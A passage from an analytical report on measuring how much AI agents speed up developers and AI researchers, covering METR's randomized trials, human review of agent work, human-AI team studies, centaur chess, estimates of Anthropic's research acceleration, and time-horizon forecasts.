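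These explanations count against the premise that a person can supply what an agent lacks in far less time than the whole task would take. The developers had context that the AI lacked, but explaining it and checking the result often took them longer than writing the code.

Some critics blamed the developers' inexperience with the tools. Fewer than half had used Cursor before, and the only one with more than 50 hours of experience with it seemed to work faster with AI. One developer is too few to confirm that explanation, but AI's effect may well vary greatly between people in ways the average doesn't show.

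The effect may also differ widely between workplaces. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyzed the trial, assuming that the effect of AI varies as much as the effects measured in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, repeated trials could find that tasks take anywhere from 55% less time with AI to almost three times as long. The probability of an average slowdown was still 66% to 79%.

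The trial's finding about perception may apply more widely than its finding about speed. The developers timed their own work and were paid to take part in a productivity study, yet they got the direction of the effect wrong. Surveys that ask people how much faster AI makes them are therefore weak evidence.

### Code that passes its tests

The trial had no results for an agent working alone, but METR soon tested one, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 18 of the developers' tasks. *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) reports that the agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed a sample of the code by hand, as a project maintainer would, and found none of it ready to use. Even code that passed had problems such as missing tests, poor documentation and formatting that broke the project's rules. METR estimated that a developer would need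 20 to 30 minutes to bring a passing version up to standard, about a third of the time the whole task would take.

These figures help explain the slowdown. Suppose a task takes 75 minutes by hand and a passing version takes 25 minutes to repair. The developer then saves 50 minutes on 38% of tasks, or 19 minutes per task on average. To save any time overall, the developer has to write instructions, wait for the agent and tell good attempts from bad ones in less than those 19 minutes.

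An autonomous score can therefore overstate an agent's value as well as understate it. If one attempt passes its tests and another fails, but each needs 25 minutes of repair, they are worth the same to the developer. The score counts the first as a complete success and the second as a complete failure.

Later agents had the same problem. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR found that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the changes by recent agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real programs. This standard is a little harsh, because human contributors can usually revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. An agent that could do the same might get many more changes accepted, but the maintainer's time would then count as part of the work.

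### Why the follow-up became unreliable

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. It included 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trusted the trial to measure the effect of AI.

| Group | Completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
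|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither interval from the second trial rules out a small slowdown. But METR believes that AI probably made these developers faster by early 2026, and that the true gain was larger than the estimates in the table, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

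Some people refused to take part in METR's study. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to risk having to do a task without AI.

Tasks missing from a trial can change its result substantially. Suppose a developer has 12 tasks of equal length. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the time for the other six by 60%, so the average saving is 30%. If the developer holds back three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial measures a saving of 20%. If the developer holds back all six, the trial measures no saving.

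TFD (2026) found a pattern consistent with this in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI saved developers 6% of their time overall, but 12% on tasks they had expected it to speed up substantially. Developers could apparently predict roughly which tasks would benefit, and these were also the tasks they had most reason to hold back from the experiment.

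Other problems affected the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. People who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. Some also said that the quality of their work, such as the amount of tests or documentation, differed with whether they could use AI. A trial that measures only time would miss such differences.

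If people keep getting more reluctant to work without AI, the performance of a person working alone will become the hardest of the three results to measure. METR proposed several remedies, including shorter trials, higher pay and a fixed task for every participant.

### Two models on one optimization task

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, November 2026) reports a pilot in which all participants used AI on the same task. Each had eight hours of active human time to reduce the running time of a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6.

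People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This compares two models, so the speedup over working without AI depends on how much Opus 4.6 helped. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast as they would have been alone, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast, but if Opus 4.6 didn't help at all, Fable 5 would make them only 1.8 times as fast. We also can't tell from the speedup what the people contributed, because Fable 5 might have done just as well alone.

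The size of the speedup depends on how quickly progress slows down. If people with Opus 4.6 had made nearly all their progress by the fifth hour, people with Fable 5 would have needed only a slight advantage to match their final result in 4.4 hours. If people with Opus 4.6 were still improving quickly in the eighth hour, the same speedup would mean a much larger difference in the final result.

Randomly assigning people to models avoids one problem with the earlier trials, since participants in the pilot could not hold back the tasks they wanted to do with AI. But the pilot used only one task, which METR had already chosen, and the running time of a script is easy to measure. Without such a measure, people would have to spend more of their eight hours deciding whether a change was an improvement, and a better model might save them less time.

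Counting active human time makes sense if people's attention limits the work. In the checkpoint calculation, too, the person's review time mattered and the agent's repeated attempts did not. But a company that pays for the agent's computing would want to count that as well.

### Studies that include the agent alone

Some developers of collaborative agents have compared an agent that works with a person against one that works alone. Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) built *Collaborative Gym*, a shared workspace in which a person and an agent can act or send messages without taking turns. The tasks were planning a trip, writing a survey of related research and analyzing tables of data.

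Real users preferred the collaborative agent's work to a fully autonomous agent's in 86% of cases for travel planning, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related research. The advantage was largest for travel, where users know things no agent can look up, such as how much walking they enjoy. This suggests that much of the benefit came from the context users provided rather than from better judgment.

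These percentages cover only cases where the team delivered a result. The users judged work they had helped shape, so they may have favored it. Nobody did the same tasks without AI, so the study can't show whether users saved time. A person who already knows where they want to stay might plan a trip faster alone.

Shao, Samuel and colleagues ran other tests with a simulated user. Researchers can repeat the same test many times with simulated users, but these users answer every question patiently and without effort, and they don't skim or get tired.

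Microsoft Research used simulated users to test Magentic-UI, an interface in which a person can edit an agent's plan, take over the web browser and approve risky actions. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues gave the system 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing the web and reading files. The system answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about each question. It asked for help on only 10% of the questions, an average of 1.1 times each.

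The score rose by more than 21 percentage points, but help on 10% of the questions could account for at most 10 of those points. Some of the rest may have come from another 18% of questions, on which the system relied on the simulated user for the final answer, though a real user who already knew the answer would have no reason to ask an agent.

GAIA reports that people working alone answered 92% of the questions correctly. The agent and its simulated user did much better than the agent alone but much worse than people, so they did not achieve team complementarity. Working with the agent could still be useful for someone who would rather answer one short question than spend ten minutes on a search, but the study didn't measure any real person's time.

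Anthropic has tested people alone, AI alone and both together, although at different times. In 2025, it asked two teams of four employees, none of them robotics experts, to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

Later, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the work alone, three times per task. It was reliable on the tasks within its abilities, but one attempt to detect the ball took much longer than the others, probably because Claude had chosen a poor algorithm. A person who noticed this could have saved time. Claude also struggled with some things that people could do, after practice, by steering the robot by hand.

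Each condition had only one team, so the early difference could have come from who was on the teams. The model that worked alone was also newer than the one that helped the team. To measure what people added, Anthropic would need to give Opus 4.7 to a new team.

### Interventions in long research tasks

AI companies have more experience than most with agents on long tasks, because their researchers often give agents work that would take a person most of a day. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

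According to Collab365 Spaces' *Long AI jobs still need human review checkpoints*, OpenAI reported that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful AI tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI published newer figures in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These are shares of all tasks, while September's figure was a share of successful tasks only. So the remaining 65% of the longer tasks in October include both failures and successes that needed help.

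A rough calculation from both sets of figures suggests that human help may have at least doubled the number of longer tasks completed over the summer. Suppose agents completed 25% of these tasks without help, about halfway between the rates for March and October. If more than half of all successes involved an intervention, the total success rate must have been above 50%.

The true effect could be smaller, because people sometimes step in when the agent would have succeeded anyway. Researchers also chose which tasks to give agents, and may have chosen harder ones when they planned to watch closely. OpenAI's figures don't include researchers working without agents, so they can't show how much time anyone saved.

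On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the need for help varied a lot with the kind of work, which the overall average doesn't show. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A person who supervises both should spend far more time on the second.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day. At that price, a researcher who can tell early that a run won't produce useful results may save more on computing than their own time costs.

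### Faster progress at Anthropic

The field evidence with the largest implications comes from Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

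METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main benchmark result as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR's team was not unanimous.

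Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR controlled its own conclusions and took no payment, but readers have to trust its judgment on the points that matter most, including AI's share of the acceleration, which METR put at perhaps 80%. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

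The comparison is between Anthropic and its own past, and no group of researchers worked without AI. The company was also hiring, which one researcher considered probably the biggest cause of the speedup. As an example of how AI could have helped, another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they could try far more ideas. This is economic complementarity, because AI makes a person's good ideas more valuable.

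Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, argues that the researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than two times. Cotra (2026) sets out the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*:

1. AI progress depends on the computing power used for training and on better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
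2. Finding better algorithms requires both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, so that the pace of improvement is proportional to the square root of labor times computing power. If AI adds only labor, labor has to increase by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more labor to keep up the pace. After several months of this, Cotra estimates that AI must multiply labor by about 10.

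The first step implies that better algorithms accounted for between half and two-thirds of earlier progress. If they accounted for half, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, because the other half would not speed up.

The result depends heavily on the second step. The table shows how much labor would have to increase under different assumptions, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

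| Importance of labor | Algorithms improve 2 times as fast | Algorithms improve 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Twice that of computing power | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |
| Equal to that of computing power (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
| Half that of computing power | 8 times | 27 times |

It also depends on METR's estimate that progress has doubled. If the true figure is 1.4, which is what METR got when it included other developers' models, Cotra's first two steps imply that labor has increased only about 2.6 to 3.2 times. That would still be a large uplift, but not an extraordinary one.

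Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* reaches a similar figure to Cotra's. It interprets a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project as implying that researchers would have to work about 8 times as fast to double overall progress. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because members of that project commented on Cotra's essay.

Cotra also points out that Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12 times from the company's internal models. This figure comes from informal emoji-reaction polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce 12 to 8, but people may misjudge a large change much more than a small one.

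Cotra compares a tenfold uplift in labor to a researcher who does ten days of work for every day that passes in the outside world. This would be different from giving each researcher nine new colleagues. The tenfold figure covers everything agents do, including work that needs no supervision, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on people.

In its interviews, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. In those parts, at least, most of the gain probably came from people and AI working together. But researchers also described "signs of life" suggesting that fully autonomous contributions could come soon.

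## When the human contribution shrinks

If agents do start making important contributions alone, a person's help will add less to their work and may eventually do harm. A reviewer who corrects some of an agent's mistakes will also spoil some work that was right. As the agent improves, the reviewer has fewer mistakes to correct and more good work to spoil.

### When review stops helping

Suppose an agent is right with probability a, and a reviewer fixes a share r of its errors but spoils a share f of its correct work. After the review, the share of correct work is

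a + (1 − a) × r − a × f

Review therefore helps only while (1 − a) × r exceeds a × f, which is the same as

a < r / (r + f)

A reviewer who fixes half of the agent's errors and spoils 5% of its correct work improves accuracy only if the agent is right less than about 91% of the time. If the agent is right 80% of the time, the reviewer corrects 10 answers in every 100 and spoils 4, for a gain of 6 points. If the agent is right 95% of the time, the reviewer corrects 2.5 and spoils 4.75, so accuracy falls by about 2 points. The agent then does better alone, so there is no team complementarity.

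The table shows the agent's accuracy above which other reviewers do harm.

| Errors fixed | 1% of correct work spoiled | 5% spoiled | 10% spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 80% | 67% |
| 50% | 98% | 91% | 83% |
| 80% | 99% | 94% | 89% |

False alarms did less harm in the checkpoint calculation because they only led to another attempt, whereas here the reviewer's change goes straight into the final work. A reviewer who overrules the agent only when sure can stay useful for much longer. But if better agents make subtler errors, reviewers will fix a smaller share of them, and the limit will fall as the agent's accuracy rises.

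The condition also treats all errors as equally harmful. If each error the reviewer fixes would have done ten times as much harm as each one they introduce, the limit in the example rises from 91% to 99%. A hospital might therefore keep a doctor in the process to prevent a few disastrous mistakes, even if the doctor slightly lowers average accuracy.

### Experiments that compare people, AI and both

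*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by roughly 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the two alone by roughly 0.23.

Human-AI teams beat both people and AI working alone by 0.46 when the people were stronger, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. This pattern is consistent with the condition if stronger AI leaves reviewers with less to fix.

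The AI's accuracy is only part of the explanation. In two of the experiments, people used an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%. To reach 90%, people must have fixed at least 63% of the AI's errors. If the people judging hotel reviews fixed, for example, 30% of the AI's errors, they must also have changed about 17% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

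Most of these experiments were very unlike long tasks. About 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Creative tasks showed a gain of 0.19 over the better of the person or the AI working alone, but this came from only 34 comparisons and could have been due to chance. The analysis also excluded tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone. This is a serious gap for the complementarity argument, which is mainly about tasks that agents fail without help.

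*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis showed no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, so newer AI might have removed the loss. But the loss reappeared when Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. Without the outliers, the loss shrinks to 0.20.

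Teams did better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of the work. The researchers treat this as something to investigate further, since those experiments may have differed in other ways too. Still, it fits how people supervise agents on long tasks. Someone who chooses the question and lets the agent run the analysis has fewer chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one than someone who second-guesses every result.

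*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) is an exception to the average. People answered 55.5% of its questions correctly alone, and people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve, so they weren't simply copying its answers. GPT-4o is much weaker than today's best models, and the same people might add less to a stronger one.

### How human help faded in chess

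Chess shows what can happen as the AI keeps improving. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played the first match in which both players could consult a chess engine, a program that searches for strong moves. Players later called these pairings of human and engine centaurs. In 2005, amateurs skilled with chess software won an open tournament that grandmasters also entered.

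Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, followed 112 players across ordinary chess games, centaur games and tournaments where engines played alone. In ordinary games, a player rated about 180 points higher was 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, chess skill made almost no difference. The engines found the moves, and the human skill that mattered was choosing, tuning and working with them. Players who were good at this were not necessarily good at chess.

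Draws also became more common, from 39% of ordinary games to 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games. Strong engines on both sides left fewer mistakes to exploit.

Human planning had its best chance to survive in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes a game in which the engines of the time favored a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame, because the opponent could set up a blockade. Edwards found a different move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to calculate.

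Such opportunities had almost disappeared by the time Edwards won the 32nd world championship. He finished with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In another game from the final, he spent 37 moves maneuvering to force one pawn forward. The rest of the plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules don't allow, and the game ended in a draw. By the time of Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026), 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, all of them draws.

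The draws don't prove that people add nothing, because both players have similar engines, and extra judgment can't produce a win if the best play leads to a draw. A 2017 tournament gives a more direct comparison because engines and centaurs played in the same event. An engine came first and the best centaur came third. This was only one event, but the result matches what the condition implies for an engine that makes very few mistakes a person can fix.

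### Why research may be different

Human direction should stay useful for longer in research than it did in chess. Chess players all have the same goal, and all the relevant facts are on the board. An engine can play millions of games against itself and quickly learn the result of each one. Researchers have to decide what is worth knowing, often rely on facts that nobody has written down, and may wait months to find out whether they chose well.

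Research also has no equivalent of a draw. When agents can finish one kind of project alone, people can give them a larger one. Suppose an agent is right on 95% of two-hour segments. The reviewer who fixes half of the errors and spoils 5% of the good work should now leave those segments alone. But the agent would still succeed only 66% of the time on a 16-hour task made of eight such segments. If the reviewer were equally good at judging whole tasks, reviewing the finished work would raise success to 80%. The person would still add value, but by reviewing the whole task instead of its segments, much as human help in chess shifted from moves to engines.

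This can't continue forever, because larger projects are harder to judge and the agent will improve at those too. Some research is already much like chess. When a program can score every attempt, as in speeding up software, an agent can learn from thousands of tries, and people may lose their advantage just as quickly.

### Three ways the human share can fall

People will contribute less if agents acquire the judgment they now lack. A research group could test for this by having agents and researchers each choose the next experiment, running both, and comparing the results without knowing who chose which. Human direction has stopped adding value when the agents' choices turn out as well as the researchers', including on projects with a lot of unwritten background. On METR's judgment tasks, models had not reached this point by November 2026.

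People will also contribute less if automatic checkers do their reviewing. Errors would still occur, but a careful human review after the automatic one would find almost nothing more. In *AutoAnalysis*, an early example, GPT models screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers, and Claude Fable 5.1 checked samples of their decisions. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

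Claude agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. These results are encouraging, but 30 papers is a small sample. Even if Claude never misses an error, a random sample of 30 would have a 5% chance of showing none if about 10% of all the papers contained one. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that models from different families may make similar mistakes. A person can't safely leave the process until larger human audits have ruled out such shared mistakes.

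A worse reason the human share can fall is that agents produce more than people can review. People then miss errors they could have caught with enough time. The signs are that reviewers spend less time on each piece of work, approve nearly everything, and later discover serious errors in work they approved.

The loss can be large. In the checkpoint calculation, a reviewer who spent 10 minutes on each segment caught 80% of bad segments, and a 16-hour task succeeded 53% of the time. Suppose agents produce eight times as much work and the reviewer spends an eighth as long on each segment. If the chance of missing an error shrinks exponentially with review time, as Lijo assumes, the reviewer now catches only 18% of bad segments. The task then succeeds about 10% of the time, hardly better than the 6% the agent achieves without a reviewer.

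People step in less often in all three cases, so a company can't tell from a fall in interventions alone which one is happening. It could give experts plenty of time to inspect a random sample of finished work. If they find many serious errors, the ordinary reviewers can't keep up. If they find few, the company could rerun some of the tasks with the automatic checker switched off. A jump in errors would mean that the checker had replaced the reviewer, and no change would suggest that the agents had improved.

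Stopping human review is reasonable when agents or checkers have become good enough. When reviewers are overwhelmed, the sensible response is to slow the agents down, build better checkers or focus review on the work where errors would do the most harm.

### Why judgment can gain value first

Even as people add less to each task, their judgment can become more valuable through economic complementarity, because the same judgment directs much more work.

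A researcher who spends one hour choosing each project and nine hours carrying it out finishes four projects in a 40-hour week. If agents take over the execution and she can keep choosing at the same pace, she can direct 40. If half of her projects produce something useful and better judgment would raise that to 60%, the improvement adds 0.4 useful results a week when she does the work herself and four when agents do it.

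Review doesn't scale as well. If she also has to spend an hour inspecting each result, she can handle only 20 projects. Easier execution therefore raises the value of a good decision at the start more than that of careful reading at the end, unless checkers take over some of the reading.

A researcher's judgment is valuable because it is the scarce input that limits how much gets done. Once an agent can choose projects equally well, her time is worth only what it adds to the agent's choices, which may be nothing. Its value could fall suddenly, just when human judgment is worth most. A higher value per hour also doesn't guarantee more work for researchers. With agents, a company with only four projects worth doing would need four hours of her time instead of 40.

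### An estimate from eight times as much code

In July 2026, Kwa, first author of METR's original time-horizon study, tried to estimate how much faster coding had raised researchers' output at Anthropic. The company had reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day into shared projects in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Research also involves thinking, planning and discussion, so this increase in code doesn't imply an equal increase in research.

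Kwa's starting point is the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If other work stays the same and code increases by a factor M, research output increases by

uplift = M^β

With M at 8 and β at one half, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. An hour of thinking or planning also becomes 2.83 times as valuable, because each hour is now paired with much more code. The result depends heavily on β, which Kwa chose based on what colleagues found reasonable. If researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, the uplift would be 1.9, and at 70% it would be 4.3.

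Cobb-Douglas fixes how easily code can substitute for other research work. A more general formula lets this vary through the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, the two are hard to substitute, and more code helps little without more thinking to go with it. When σ is above 1, extra code can make up for less thinking. If g is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, and researchers divide their time in the best way, then

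uplift = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

Nobody outside the company knows g, but Kwa could calculate it for each value of σ from the eightfold rise in code output.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup in coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
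| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how easily code can substitute for thinking. If code can't substitute, researchers move their time out of coding, so coding must have become extremely fast for code output to still rise eightfold, and the time freed for other work raises their output. If code substitutes easily, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest speedup explains the same increase. The estimates agree this closely partly by luck, because the effect of σ nearly cancels out when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4.

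The model also tests how strict the bottleneck is. If every unit of research needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thinking, even instant coding would free only the half of the week that researchers used to spend on it. They could then do twice as much thinking and would need only twice as much code, which doesn't fit the eightfold increase. Kwa considers values of σ below 0.5 implausible because they would require coding to be more than 23 times as fast. On this evidence, human judgment limits research at Anthropic, but more code is still of some use.

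That conclusion depends on the new code being as good as the old, but AI may write longer programs. In METR's first trial with developers, those who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. If Anthropic's code is longer by that factor, the real increase is 4.4 times and the uplift is about 2. Kwa doubts that length explains most of the rise, because code output more than doubled between late 2025 and early 2026, when AI was already writing most of the code.

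Some of the new code may also be barely useful. At METR, people have used AI for work they would never have done by hand, such as drawing diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on one another and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Researchers may write more code than they need because coding has become fun. If much of the eightfold increase is like this, it doesn't show that code has made up for scarce judgment, and the bottleneck could be tighter than the table suggests.

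AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7, and Kwa settles on about 2.5. If AI also sped up all other work by 1.3 times, an uplift of 2.83 would rise to 3.22.

Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thinks this relies too heavily on one measure. He argues that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of only 1.6. They disagree about how useful the code is, which Anthropic could examine with its own records. Kwa also mentions that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did, so Claude had already replaced a human reviewer for part of this work.

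### How soon AI could replace top researchers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects human judgment to lose its advantage in AI research soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They define its arrival roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.

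A company could reach this point and still benefit from people, because the definition compares AI alone with people alone and doesn't rule out that the two together would do better than either. The group's other milestone, which requires AI to be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, comes closer to full replacement. The authors give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

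Lifland and colleagues used several methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, gave a date between July and September 2027. Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the scenarios in which AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In the model's median scenario, AI's research taste had already matched that of a typical human researcher by September 2026. This assumption came from fitting the model, not from direct measurement.

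The forecast changed quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that the forecast dates had barely moved. At that time, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the others, saw only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The largest reason for the later change was METR's assessment that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace.

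That evidence is weakest where human judgment matters most. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR measured progress with a combined score from many tests, most of which have clear goals and verifiable results. Faster improvement on such tests doesn't necessarily mean equally fast improvement at choosing what to study. Kwa quotes Anthropic's own description of the acceleration in April as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

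Some people therefore expect a longer gap between automating coding and automating judgment. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, from an earlier project by the same group, treated the two as separate milestones. Its superhuman coder can implement experiments far faster than the best human programmer but need not choose ideas or set priorities as well as a person. In a discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one commenter expected automated coding sooner than Eli Lifland did, but expected AI that beats top experts later than he did.

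The argument for a lag is that feedback on choices of research direction is slow. Even when a result arrives, an agent can't easily tell whether a different choice would have been better, and developers can't give it thousands of such results in the time it takes to train a model.

Those who expect AI to replace human judgment quickly have two good replies. Judgment learned on tasks with quick feedback may carry over to other tasks, and the improvement in models' evaluation designs over the past year suggests that some of it does. Agents also speed up feedback by running experiments that would have taken people weeks to set up. If both effects are strong, the gap between models' coding ability and their judgment could close within months.

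Both effects should be strongest in AI research, where a company can test many ideas just by running code. A hospital testing ways to reduce missed appointments has to wait to see whether patients turn up. Someone who knows that hospital well could remain useful there long after AI companies stop needing human researchers.

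## How to read time horizons when a person is involved

Forecasts of when AI will replace researchers often extend the trend in time horizons. Someone deciding what to hand to an agent next week looks at the same number, but wants to know how much of their own time the agent will save. Time horizons are a poor guide to that, partly because they are imprecise and partly because METR measures them with nobody helping the agent.

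### The current estimates

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the best public models had 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days for a skilled person. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make them ten times longer in a year. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

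METR needed new tasks because the older suite had so few long ones that the estimates for strong models became very uncertain. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks took people 16 hours.

| Model, on METR's older tasks | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
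| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. The new tasks still have this problem, since Newsroom America says the human times for the longest ones are also estimates.

The old and new figures can't simply be joined into one trend line. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of 12 hours. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from then, they would have reached nearly 70 hours by November instead of 27. The gap may exist because Opus 4.6's true horizon was near the bottom of its confidence interval, because the new tasks are harder than old ones of the same length, or because METR's best result came from a model that was already some months old.

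Two outside analyses examined how much the estimates depend on METR's methods. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may come from very few attempts. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because someone who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task takes longer than that. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

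For a forecaster, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress at the current pace, but for someone choosing what to delegate, it is the difference between 12 hours and 62. The trend's doubling time could also be wrong if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks. This hasn't been tested, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

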